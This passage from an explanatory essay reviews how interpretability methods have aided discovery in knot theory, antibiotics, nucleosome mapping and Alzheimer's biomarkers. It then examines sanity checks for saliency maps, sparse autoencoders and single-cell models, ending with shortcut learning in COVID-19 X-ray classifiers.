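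They then averaged the derivatives as described above, and retrained the network ten times to get error bars. Three numbers stood out, all describing the cusp, the region right next to the knot. A tube around the string has a surface like a doughnut's, which can be cut open and flattened into a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, goes once around the string. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, μ is a complex number whose real part measures how far the parallelogram leans. A second network given only the three numbers, λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ, predicted the signature about as well as the first.

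From here on, people did the work. The relation between the three numbers and the signature was curved, but the mathematicians found a combination that straightened it, which they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|².

A rectangle has a slope of zero. For a knot with the catalogue name 12a52, λ is 27.7228 and μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so the slope is

27.7228 × (−1.2838) / (1.2838² + 0.5145²) = −18.6.

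Its signature is −8, and twice that is −16. A linear model using only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope captured everything the network had extracted from the geometry.

The team first conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proofs, explains why. Adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and 2σ by about −8q. A hundred twists therefore widen the gap by about 100, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random knots seldom look like this, so the team had to construct such examples deliberately.

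The twisting creates very short loops in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, inj(K), is small when there are such loops, and it was among the next most important measurements in the attribution. With it, the mathematicians could prove that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

for every hyperbolic knot K and some constant c. The proof does not involve a network. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, limits how complicated that surface can be, and then applies an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland for calculating the signature from such surfaces. The exact value of c is unknown, but it must be at least 0.234, and the data suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

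This counts as a discovery, and it has consequences elsewhere, such as a lower limit on the complexity of certain surfaces in four dimensions, which seems to be the first such limit obtained from hyperbolic geometry.

### Antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured how 39,312 compounds affected the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained graph networks, which treat a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as links, to predict both properties. They then ran the networks on 12,076,365 compounds and looked for those with high predicted antibiotic activity and low predicted toxicity.

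For the best candidates, they used a removal-based attribution method. A search program strips atoms and bonds from the edge of a molecule, runs the remaining piece through the network, and continues with the pieces that still score highly. The search ends with a rationale, a small substructure that has a high predicted activity on its own. They hypothesized that compounds with the same rationale form a class, and that an entire class may act on bacteria.

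The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds that inhibited *S. aureus* were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against MRSA, the strains that resist methicillin and related drugs, and against enterococci that resist vancomycin. Bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it reduced the number of bacteria roughly tenfold.

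The laboratory results hold whether or not the rationales are correct. The rationales are less certain, because the network trained on complete compounds and a fragment can look quite unlike them, so the fragment's score may be unreliable. Active compounds were more common in these classes, which is good evidence that the fragments are related to antibacterial activity but does not explain how the compounds act. The researchers needed separate experiments for that, which suggested that the compounds disrupt an electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane.

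A molecule that works in mice may also still fail as a medicine. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials because they are toxic or don't work.

### DNA and the enzyme that cuts it

In cells, DNA winds around clusters of proteins, and each cluster with its DNA is called a nucleosome. Nucleosomes cover parts of the sequence, so their positions affect which genes are active. To map them, biologists add an enzyme called MNase, which cuts exposed DNA and leaves the wrapped parts intact, and then sequence the surviving fragments. But MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, especially those rich in the letters A and T, so the map reflects this bias as well as the positions of the nucleosomes.

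McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, found a way to separate the two by reading a network they had trained to predict, from yeast DNA sequence, how many fragments end at each position. Most attribution methods would give each letter of the sequence one score for its effect on the entire predicted map, so if a letter raises the signal in one place and lowers it in another, the effects cancel. Their method, PISA, gives each letter a separate Shapley value for every position in the output. According to the documentation for their software, BPReveal, the scores are logarithmic, so a score of 0.7 means that the letter roughly doubles the predicted signal at that position.

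In a network trained on how accessible fruit fly DNA is, a repeated CA sequence lowered the signal at its own position and raised it on both sides. Its total score was about zero, so an ordinary method would have missed it. When the researchers simulated replacing 712 such repeats with random letters, the dip and the raised edges flattened out, but the total signal hardly changed.

In the yeast network, the enzyme's preferences appeared as a narrow band of strong scores close to the predicted cuts. To isolate them, McAnany and colleagues compared each letter's scores for the two ends of a fragment. A letter that affects where the nucleosome sits shifts both ends equally, while one that only affects how easily the enzyme cuts matters just for the nearby end. For example, if a letter close to the left end scores 0.8 for that end and 0.3 for the right end, the nucleosome accounts for 0.3 and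 the enzyme for the other 0.5.

After making this subtraction across the genome, the team trained one network on the enzyme's share and a second on the remaining signal. The second network's scores showed almost none of the band near the cuts, and less than remained after two existing correction methods. The test is clearly weakened by using the same kind of score as the correction, and bias that does not appear in this band could remain. More reassuringly, the sequences that now stood out were ones biologists already associated with nucleosomes, such as the binding sites of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1.

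The enzyme's bias was also already known. Gutiérrez, Millán-Zambrano and colleagues (2017) had tried to remove it by other means in *Subtracting the sequence bias from partially digested MNase-seq data*. The cleaned network mostly added detail about where nucleosomes sit and how far each sequence's influence reaches. For example, an Abf1 site affected nucleosomes over about 750 letters, often more strongly on one side than the other.

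This lopsidedness led to a more original hypothesis. In simulation, the researchers inserted an Abf1 site at every position along the sequence and recorded on which side it disturbed the predicted nucleosomes. At certain points the effect switched from the left of the inserted site to its right, as if something there blocked it. Using four binding sites, they found 4,498 such barriers. More than half were less than 100 letters from a boundary between the domains into which the yeast genome folds, as mapped by Micro-C, an independent experimental technique. Some of this agreement is expected, because barriers and boundaries are both more common near the starts of genes.

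Most of the barriers were not near a known protein binding site. Many contained several short runs of the letter A instead. The idea that these runs help to divide the genome into domains came from the model. No known yeast protein binds to them and the mechanism is unknown, so the idea still needs a direct test.

The team tested the network's predictions about nucleosomes in living yeast. They used a search program to find up to three DNA changes that would uncover a particular binding site. In one design, two of the changes created a new Abf1 site. The researchers made the changes in yeast, mapped the nucleosomes again, and found that the nucleosome had moved as predicted. They also built two other designed strains. One behaved as predicted, but in the other the nucleosome was not where the network had predicted. The Stowers Institute (2026), where most of the work took place, announced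 that "The predictions worked", which leaves out the failure. Three strains are too few to estimate how often such designs succeed.

### Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences, including such fragments, and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. Pleiades had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. A second network combined Pleiades's outputs for a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person had Alzheimer's disease.

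Goodfire published an analysis of this classifier, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, on its own website in January 2026. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and research, so the result is also advertising. Probes showed that Pleiades accurately represented both the length and the methylation of a fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used derivatives to find which features the classifier depended on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work linked it to Alzheimer's disease.

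The hypothesis was therefore that fragment lengths alone can help detect the disease. Goodfire tested it with a logistic regression, without using Pleiades to make the predictions. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They had data on 81 people from an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They resampled these data 100 times and kept the 11 features that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. The test set was 25 people from another cohort.

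| Features in the model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals are very wide and overlap a great deal. An AUC of 0.7 is compatible with both the length model and the methylation model. This overlap does not prove that the models are equally good. Because they ranked the same 25 people, an interval for the difference between the two AUCs would have been more informative. With so few people, a single case can also change an AUC considerably. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/12, or about 0.08.

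Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease itself or may be correlated with a confounder. One possible confounder is sample handling. If blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells in the tube die and release long pieces of DNA, so a difference in how clinics handle samples from patients and healthy volunteers could look like a sign of disease. The independent cohort offers some protection against this because it differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly laboratory conditions. It would not help if both studies had the same difference in handling between patients' samples and the others.

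The researchers also tested the final model on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (AUC 0.51, interval 0.41–0.62). They take this as a sign that the model responds specifically to Alzheimer's disease rather than to brain degeneration in general. The result is encouraging, but a model may also fail on a new dataset because the samples were processed differently. Ruling that out would require Alzheimer's samples from the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples. Goodfire said validation in larger cohorts was under way.

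### Proof, experiment and a small cohort

The knot theorem has by far the strongest confirmation. Its proof covers every hyperbolic knot, including knots unlike any in the training data, and would hold even if someone found a mistake in the network's code. The first conjecture was supported only by data, and it was false despite support from millions of knots. No result in biology can have the certainty of a proof, but the failed conjecture shows that a pattern can pass every test on data collected in the usual way and still be false.

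An experiment rules out the kind of confounding that is a problem in the Alzheimer's study. Wong and colleagues chose which bacteria to treat with the compounds, and McAnany and colleagues chose which DNA to change, so no hidden factor determined which samples got the treatment. But each experiment supports only the claim it tested. Biologists already knew that Abf1 positions nucleosomes, so moving one with a new Abf1 site is good evidence that the network is accurate but little evidence about runs of the letter A.

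The Alzheimer's test included only 25 people and was not an experiment. Goodfire has a reasonable hypothesis with one favourable result. Its description of the work as "an early proof-of-concept" is fair, and more accurate than the title, which presents the biomarkers as already identified.

### Would ordinary analysis have been enough?

A discovery made with interpretability might have been just as easy without it, and this is most likely for fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours from blood, and anyone with the sequencing data can calculate them. A researcher who tried the obvious properties of DNA fragments one by one would have got to length fairly soon. Goodfire claims only that reading Pleiades helped to decide which hypothesis to test first. That can be valuable when each test takes years, but this test was a logistic regression, which is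 quick to run.

Drug researchers can also do without rationales to some extent. In 2020, members of the same MIT laboratory used a network's predictions alone to find halicin, a compound that killed bacteria in mice. Chemists have also grouped active molecules by shared substructures for decades. Rationales probably save effort by identifying a whole class of molecules at once, and they give chemists a substructure to modify. It is harder to argue that researchers would have missed the new antibiotics without them.

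For knots, the answer is mixed. Davies and colleagues compare their attribution method to sensitivity analysis in classical statistics, and the relation is visible in a plot of the signature against the real part of μ. But mathematicians had studied both quantities for decades without making that plot. Davies and colleagues note in the paper with the proofs that a widely used table of knots listed the real part of μ without its sign, which may help explain why. Anyone who plotted those values would have seen knots with positive and negative signatures lying on top of one another. Conventional software could have found the pattern with the right data, but the network's results gave mathematicians a reason to look for it.

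The case for PISA is stronger because McAnany and colleagues ran a conventional method on the same genome. That method found most of the Abf1 and Reb1 sites, but it could not find the 12,791 runs of A, or the 1,543 sites for a protein called Rsc3, without also returning many false ones. Whether such a short sequence matters depends on the surrounding sequence, which the network had learned something about.

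Interpretation probably helped most with the other mathematical problem that Davies, Veličković and colleagues studied. Mathematicians attach a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial to each pair of permutations (reorderings of a list). A conjecture about 40 years old holds that one can calculate the polynomial from a certain unlabeled graph. The graphs in the study had up to 362,880 points, too many for anyone to learn much by looking at them, and summary statistics would have discarded the structure that mattered.

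A network predicted the polynomials from the unlabelled graphs with reasonable accuracy. The team then used derivatives to find the 1% of points that most affected its predictions. Each link in the graph stands for swapping two items in the list. Among the selected points, swaps involving the first or last item were more common than expected, although the network's input did not include which items each link swapped. The pattern persisted over ten retrainings. It led the mathematicians to split each graph into two simpler parts, one of them a high-dimensional cube, and to prove a formula for the polynomial based on those parts.

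Making that particular split still requires the labels. The team therefore conjectured that any split of the same general kind gives the right answer, which would settle the old problem if true. They checked about three million graphs, and more than 130,000 larger ones, and found no exceptions.

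## How can a true explanation be told from a merely plausible one?

The mathematicians who studied knots could check a pattern they found with a network by proving it. Most researchers can't do this, and their explanations can be wrong in two ways. An explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may accurately describe a model that is wrong about the world. In the Alzheimer's study, the classifier may not have relied on the lengths of DNA fragments, or it may have relied on them only because clinics handled patients' samples differently. Researchers could find the first mistake by studying the classifier further, but they would need other blood samples to find the second.

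Posner and colleagues recount an old example from the philosophy of science that makes the difference clear. When the sun stands at an angle θ, a flagpole's height h and the length s of its shadow obey

h = s × tan θ.

A network trained to predict flagpoles' heights from their shadows could be perfectly accurate, and a researcher could extract the exact formula it uses. That formula would correctly explain the network's predictions, but not why a flagpole is as tall as it is. The pole causes the shadow, so lengthening the shadow would not make the pole taller.

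### Maps that ignore the model

Attribution methods for images produce a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that most affected the network's output. People used to judge these maps largely by eye. If the network's answer was "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a stricter test, which compares a method's map for the trained network with its map for a network with random weights. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so the random network has learned nothing. If the two maps are the same, the map can't depend on what the trained network learned, however sensible it looks.

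A weighted sum f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ passes this test easily. Its derivatives are w₁ and w₂, so new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights one block at a time, from the output layer downwards, and after each step redrew the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomising the weights |
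|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output with respect to the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer, drawn as a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Derivative multiplied by the pixel's brightness, or a refinement of this | Signs change at once, but the bird's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Derivative, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
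| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The outline remains in the third row because of the multiplication. A pixel with a brightness of 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map of any network, trained or not. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps from the trained and randomised networks still looked alike. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

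In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the disease.

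Adebayo and colleagues also processed the same images with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, and it looks plausible because it outlines the objects in the image.

A randomisation test can reject an explanation but can't confirm that it is true. A method that turned the model's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. Other measures of quality can't reliably confirm an explanation either. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM outperform other methods on several of these measures, even though both fail the randomisation tests.

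No single method has replaced the ones that failed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, and some researchers repaired the others. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the shape of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map when it should. Other researchers build the explanation into the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that scores each patch of the picture, and reports that the resulting maps change a good deal when the weights are random. It concludes that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test can't establish that.

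### Readable features from a network that has learned nothing

Researchers who study language models have largely moved from marking inputs to naming internal features with sparse autoencoders, and the same control applies there. An autoencoder may produce tens of thousands of features, so people usually leave the naming and the scoring to another language model:

1. Collect the passages of text in which a feature is most active.
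2. Have the language model write an explanation of what they have in common.
3. Give it the explanation and further passages with some words marked, and have it judge whether these are the words that activate the feature.
4. Score its answers by AUC. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random. As a control, they used trained models in which every word got a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no feature could track a word. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped,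 while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

A network that has learned nothing can yield readable features because its input is already structured. Write a word's vector as x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, and

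Wx = (WD)z.

The same few properties are still active, but along new directions, where an autoencoder can find them. Real networks also contain steps other than multiplication. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve the structure and perhaps sharpen it.

The features of trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks, it generally stayed low, so most of those features probably stood for one word or a few.

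Critics of the paper focused on this. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that an explanation such as "activates on this word" is the easiest kind to get right, which would explain the high scores. The commenter also quotes an experiment published in 2023 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its researchers also found many single-word features in a random network, but could make little sense of the rest. Several people in the discussion accept the results and blame the scoring method.

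The replies are probably right, and they disagree with Heap and colleagues less than it seems. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and the replies support this. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

### Random autoencoders, and features that depend on the seed

Researchers can also keep the language model as it is and randomise the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among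 the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, while keeping some components at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts. In one version, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Training could therefore determine up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²), so these autoencoders were not entirely random. Even so, if the normal autoencoders had learned features with real meaning, they should have outscored the restricted ones by more.

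Normal autoencoders also learn different features from one another. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features appeared across different starting weights. This may matter less than it seems to, because two autoencoders can share no features and still describe the same plane. For example, one might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. A researcher can then have some confidence that the model represents something in that plane, but much less that it uses one particular direction as a unit.

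Testing many features can also produce false positives (*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, 2025). The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features each, so about 3,700 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance alone.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Like a property that a probe can read, a feature that correlates with the answer may play no part in producing it, because it may only accompany another feature that does. To separate the two, a researcher changes one feature and leaves everything else alone. With a sparse autoencoder, one can remove feature k from a layer's activity h by calculating

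h′ = h − aₖdₖ,

where aₖ is the strength of the feature and dₖ is its direction. The rest of the network then runs on h′ instead of h. If the output changes, this direction affects it, because nothing else was different. Doctors can never treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, but anyone can run a network twice on the same input. That makes an intervention on a network cleaner than most experiments in medicine.

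Switching off part of a system to test whether it matters can make an important part look irrelevant or an unnecessary part look essential. Suppose two units a and b both equal 1 and the output is max(a, b). Setting either one to 0 while leaving the other alone changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which later parts of a language model partly made up for components that had been switched off. It also describes the opposite error in zebra finches. When scientists suddenly silence one region of the bird's brain, it stops singing properly because the silencing disrupts other regions downstream, but after permanent damage to the same region, its song recovers.

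A successful intervention also doesn't show that the feature's label is correct. On Korznikov and colleagues' test of editing specific facts in a language model, the handicapped autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. So researchers should also use controls for interventions, comparing the effect with that of changing a random direction by the same amount. Predicting beforehand which outputs will change and which will stay the same is better still, because predictions based on a wrong label will usually be wrong for some outputs.

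### What single-cell models had learned

Posner and colleagues object that an explanation may pass all these tests and still be true only of the model. Apart from the orbit predictor, their main evidence comes from Geneformer and scGPT, two foundation models trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. According to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, Geneformer represents each cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active they are compared with their usual level, and learns by predicting genes hidden from the list. scGPT also receives each gene's activity level, grouped into broad ranges.

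Both are transformers, which calculate attention scores that measure how much each gene's internal representation draws on every other gene's. Biologists hoped these scores would show which genes control which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea using experiments in which scientists turned down one gene at a time in leukaemia cells and recorded which other genes' activity changed. If the attention scores reflect control, they should be higher for the genes whose activity changed.

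| Method of ranking genes | AUC, leukaemia cells | AUC, retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention scores | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Ordinary correlation between two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much a gene varies between untreated cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of each gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The same three properties plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The third row is the most damaging, because its ranking is the same whichever gene the scientists turned down. Genes that already vary a lot probably respond to almost any disturbance. Adding attention to the three simple properties changed the AUC by −0.0004 in the leukaemia cells and by +0.0001 in the retinal cells. So although attention beat correlation in the retinal cells, it added almost nothing to predictions based on the properties of individual genes.

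Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of scores. When he switched off the 50 heads whose scores best matched a database of known regulatory relations, the AUC went from 0.704 to 0.701, a change that chance could explain. Switching off 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697, which chance could not easily explain. The predictions therefore did not depend on the supposedly regulatory heads.

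This is good evidence against one popular way of reading these models, but they may still contain knowledge of gene regulation outside attention, which is only one part of a transformer. Kendiukhov explicitly leaves that possibility open. He also had no positive control, a case with known regulatory relations that his tests should have detected. After he corrected for how active each gene is, the match between attention and the database fell from an AUC of 0.66 to 0.54, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in his discussion that 97% of the regulatory signal survives such a correction. The comparison with simple gene properties does not depend on either figure.

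### Do these models predict better than an average?

If a model can't predict what happens when someone switches off a gene, there may be no mechanism in it to find. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well five foundation models and two other deep networks predicted the activity of all genes after a change to one or two of them. None of the seven beat the deliberately simple methods used for comparison. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), from the drug company Pfizer, also report a simple method that did better than the best deep networks.

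*Systema* compares scGPT and two other specialised methods with simple averages on ten datasets. For a gene that no one has switched off before, one baseline predicts the average of all the cells in which scientists changed some gene. For a pair of genes, another baseline averages the results of switching off each gene separately. If a third gene has an activity of 4 in cells without X and 6 in cells without Y, this baseline predicts 5 for cells without either. These averages did about as well as the specialised methods. An average contains no mechanism, so matching its accuracy does not show that a model has learned one.

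Some results are more positive. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* mentions newer comparisons that use measures on which foundation models do better, and considers the question open. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* finds that many of these models help when scientists have only one labelled cell of each type. This is useful for sorting cells but provides little evidence about which genes control others. Geneformer's developer says in *Current opinions on large cellular models* that her team used the model to find a new regulator in heart muscle cells and possible drug targets for heart muscle disease, and confirmed both in cell experiments. Confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell how much the model contributed without knowing how many predictions failed or how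 often a simpler method would succeed.

Protein models have done better. In ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, sparse autoencoders found features that match binding sites and recurring structural shapes. Biologists had established these by other means, so the match is evidence that the model learned something real. A likely reason for the difference is that surviving protein sequences carry traces of what each part of a protein does, since a mutation that ruins a binding site often harms the organism and disappears. Genes, by contrast, can be active together for many reasons besides one controlling the other, such as belonging to the same type of cell. Still, the protein features Posner and colleagues mention were already known to biology, and a match with a known site does not show that ESM-2 uses the feature.

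As a remedy, Posner and colleagues propose building networks from reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some variables and a rule for how they change. They admit that no existing system fully does this, and that larger ordinary models might yet develop such mechanisms. Their distinction between model and world is correct, and the single-cell results illustrate it well. The distinction limits what we can prove by reading a model, but reading one can still suggest ideas, as when the network trained on knots led mathematicians to a theorem even though it contained no proof.

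### Five principles for claims about mechanisms

Hu and colleagues borrow from neuroscience, where researchers have argued for decades about what they may conclude from recording or damaging parts of a brain. They start from the point that every result depends on how someone measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons, features or larger circuits, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read off what an animal was doing after leaving out the neurons that seemed to specialise in it.
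2. Separate the information a network contains from the information it uses.
3. Separate showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Separate the roles of the parts from the way they work together. When scientists briefly silenced a planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
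5. Look for what stays the same across seeds, models and conditions, and if necessary return to the first principle with a better choice of what to study.

These principles would have prevented some of the mistakes described above. The second requires the kind of test in which Kendiukhov switched off Geneformer's regulatory heads, and the fifth would expose autoencoder features that disappear when the seed changes. But they don't guarantee that an explanation is true of the model. None of the five requires comparison with a random network or a simple baseline, although Hu and colleagues cite the saliency results when they discuss measurement. The principles also don't specify how much evidence is enough, so two researchers could follow all five and still disagree about what a feature does.

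The principles also don't show whether a model is right about the world. The flagpole network could satisfy all of them, since it contains and uses the formula, each part has a clear role, and retraining would give the same result. Yet it has cause and effect the wrong way round. Hu and colleagues accept this limit. They see a mechanism found in a model as a source of precise hypotheses, and say that independent evidence has to settle whether those hypotheses hold. This modest claim fits the results from antibiotics and yeast better than Posner and colleagues' general pessimism does.

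### Feeling that one understands

A plausible explanation can also stop people from looking further. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI tools may leave scientists believing they understand more of the world than they do. They describe three such illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something. They may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. And they may take the tools to be free of any point of view. Messeri and Crockett draw on earlier research on human reasoning and did not measure how often these illusions occur in laboratories, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The saliency maps are a clear example of the first illusion, because people looked at maps of edges and thought they were seeing how a network recognises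 birds.

An explanation that has passed checks it could have failed is more trustworthy than one that only gives a feeling of understanding. Suppose someone finds a feature in a single-cell model and concludes that gene A switches on gene B. The first four checks below need only a computer, so it makes sense to do them before paying for laboratory work.

1. **Random model.** Repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights. If an equally convincing feature turns up, the first one is not evidence of anything the model learned.
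2. **Simple baseline.** See whether the correlation between A and B, or B's variability alone, predicts the experimental results just as well. If it does, the model has added nothing to the case for A controlling B.
3. **Intervention.** Remove the feature and see whether the model's prediction for B falls while its predictions for unrelated genes stay put. Removing a random direction of the same size should do less.
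4. **Other seeds and models.** Retrain the autoencoder and look for the feature in a model with a different design, to rule out a quirk of one training run.
5. **New data.** Write the hypothesis down, then test it on cells from other donors and another laboratory. This can expose differences in how one laboratory prepared its samples. It can't show whether A controls B or a third gene controls both.
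6. **Experiment.** Switch off A in living cells and measure B. If B falls, A affects it, though perhaps through other genes. Measuring at several times helps here, because a direct effect should appear early.

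## How does interpretability make a deployed predictor safer?

A hospital that uses a diagnostic model needs to know whether the model will make dangerous mistakes, but doesn't need to learn any biology from it. Interpreting the model might help developers find shortcuts it has learned before release, let engineers calculate how far its predictions could ever stray, or help a doctor decide whether to follow a particular prediction. Developers and engineers have had some success with this, but doctors and other users have had much less.

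### Finding shortcuts before release

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned.

The researchers first rebuilt a typical training set. Its 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The 112,120 X-rays without the disease came from a single American hospital, which released them in 2017, before the disease existed. Every difference between the two sources, such as the cropping or the style of lettering, was therefore perfectly correlated with COVID-19. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case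 confounding. Testing a network on images from these two sources could not show whether it had learned to recognise the disease or only the source.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on these images and tested them both on new images from the same sources and on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They then swapped the two collections and repeated the experiment. With one training set, the average AUC fell from 0.995 on familiar sources to 0.70 elsewhere, a loss of 60% of the networks' advantage over guessing. With the other, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76, a loss of 47%.

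The researchers checked some less worrying explanations for the drop in performance. Performance dropped at least as much for simpler models at the outside hospitals. Many of the Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but the drop persisted when the researchers counted only patients with signs of the disease that a radiologist could see on the X-ray.

The outside test had found that something was wrong, but not what. For that, DeGrave and colleagues used an attribution method called expected gradients, which compares a patient's X-ray x with X-rays x′ of people without COVID-19. The score of pixel i is the average of

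(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where f is the network's output, and the derivative is taken at many blends of x and x′. The resulting maps sometimes marked the lungs. They also often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look at any of these to diagnose COVID-19.

As a second method, the researchers trained generative networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 collection, and vice versa. These networks clouded or cleared the lungs, as real disease or recovery would, but they also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

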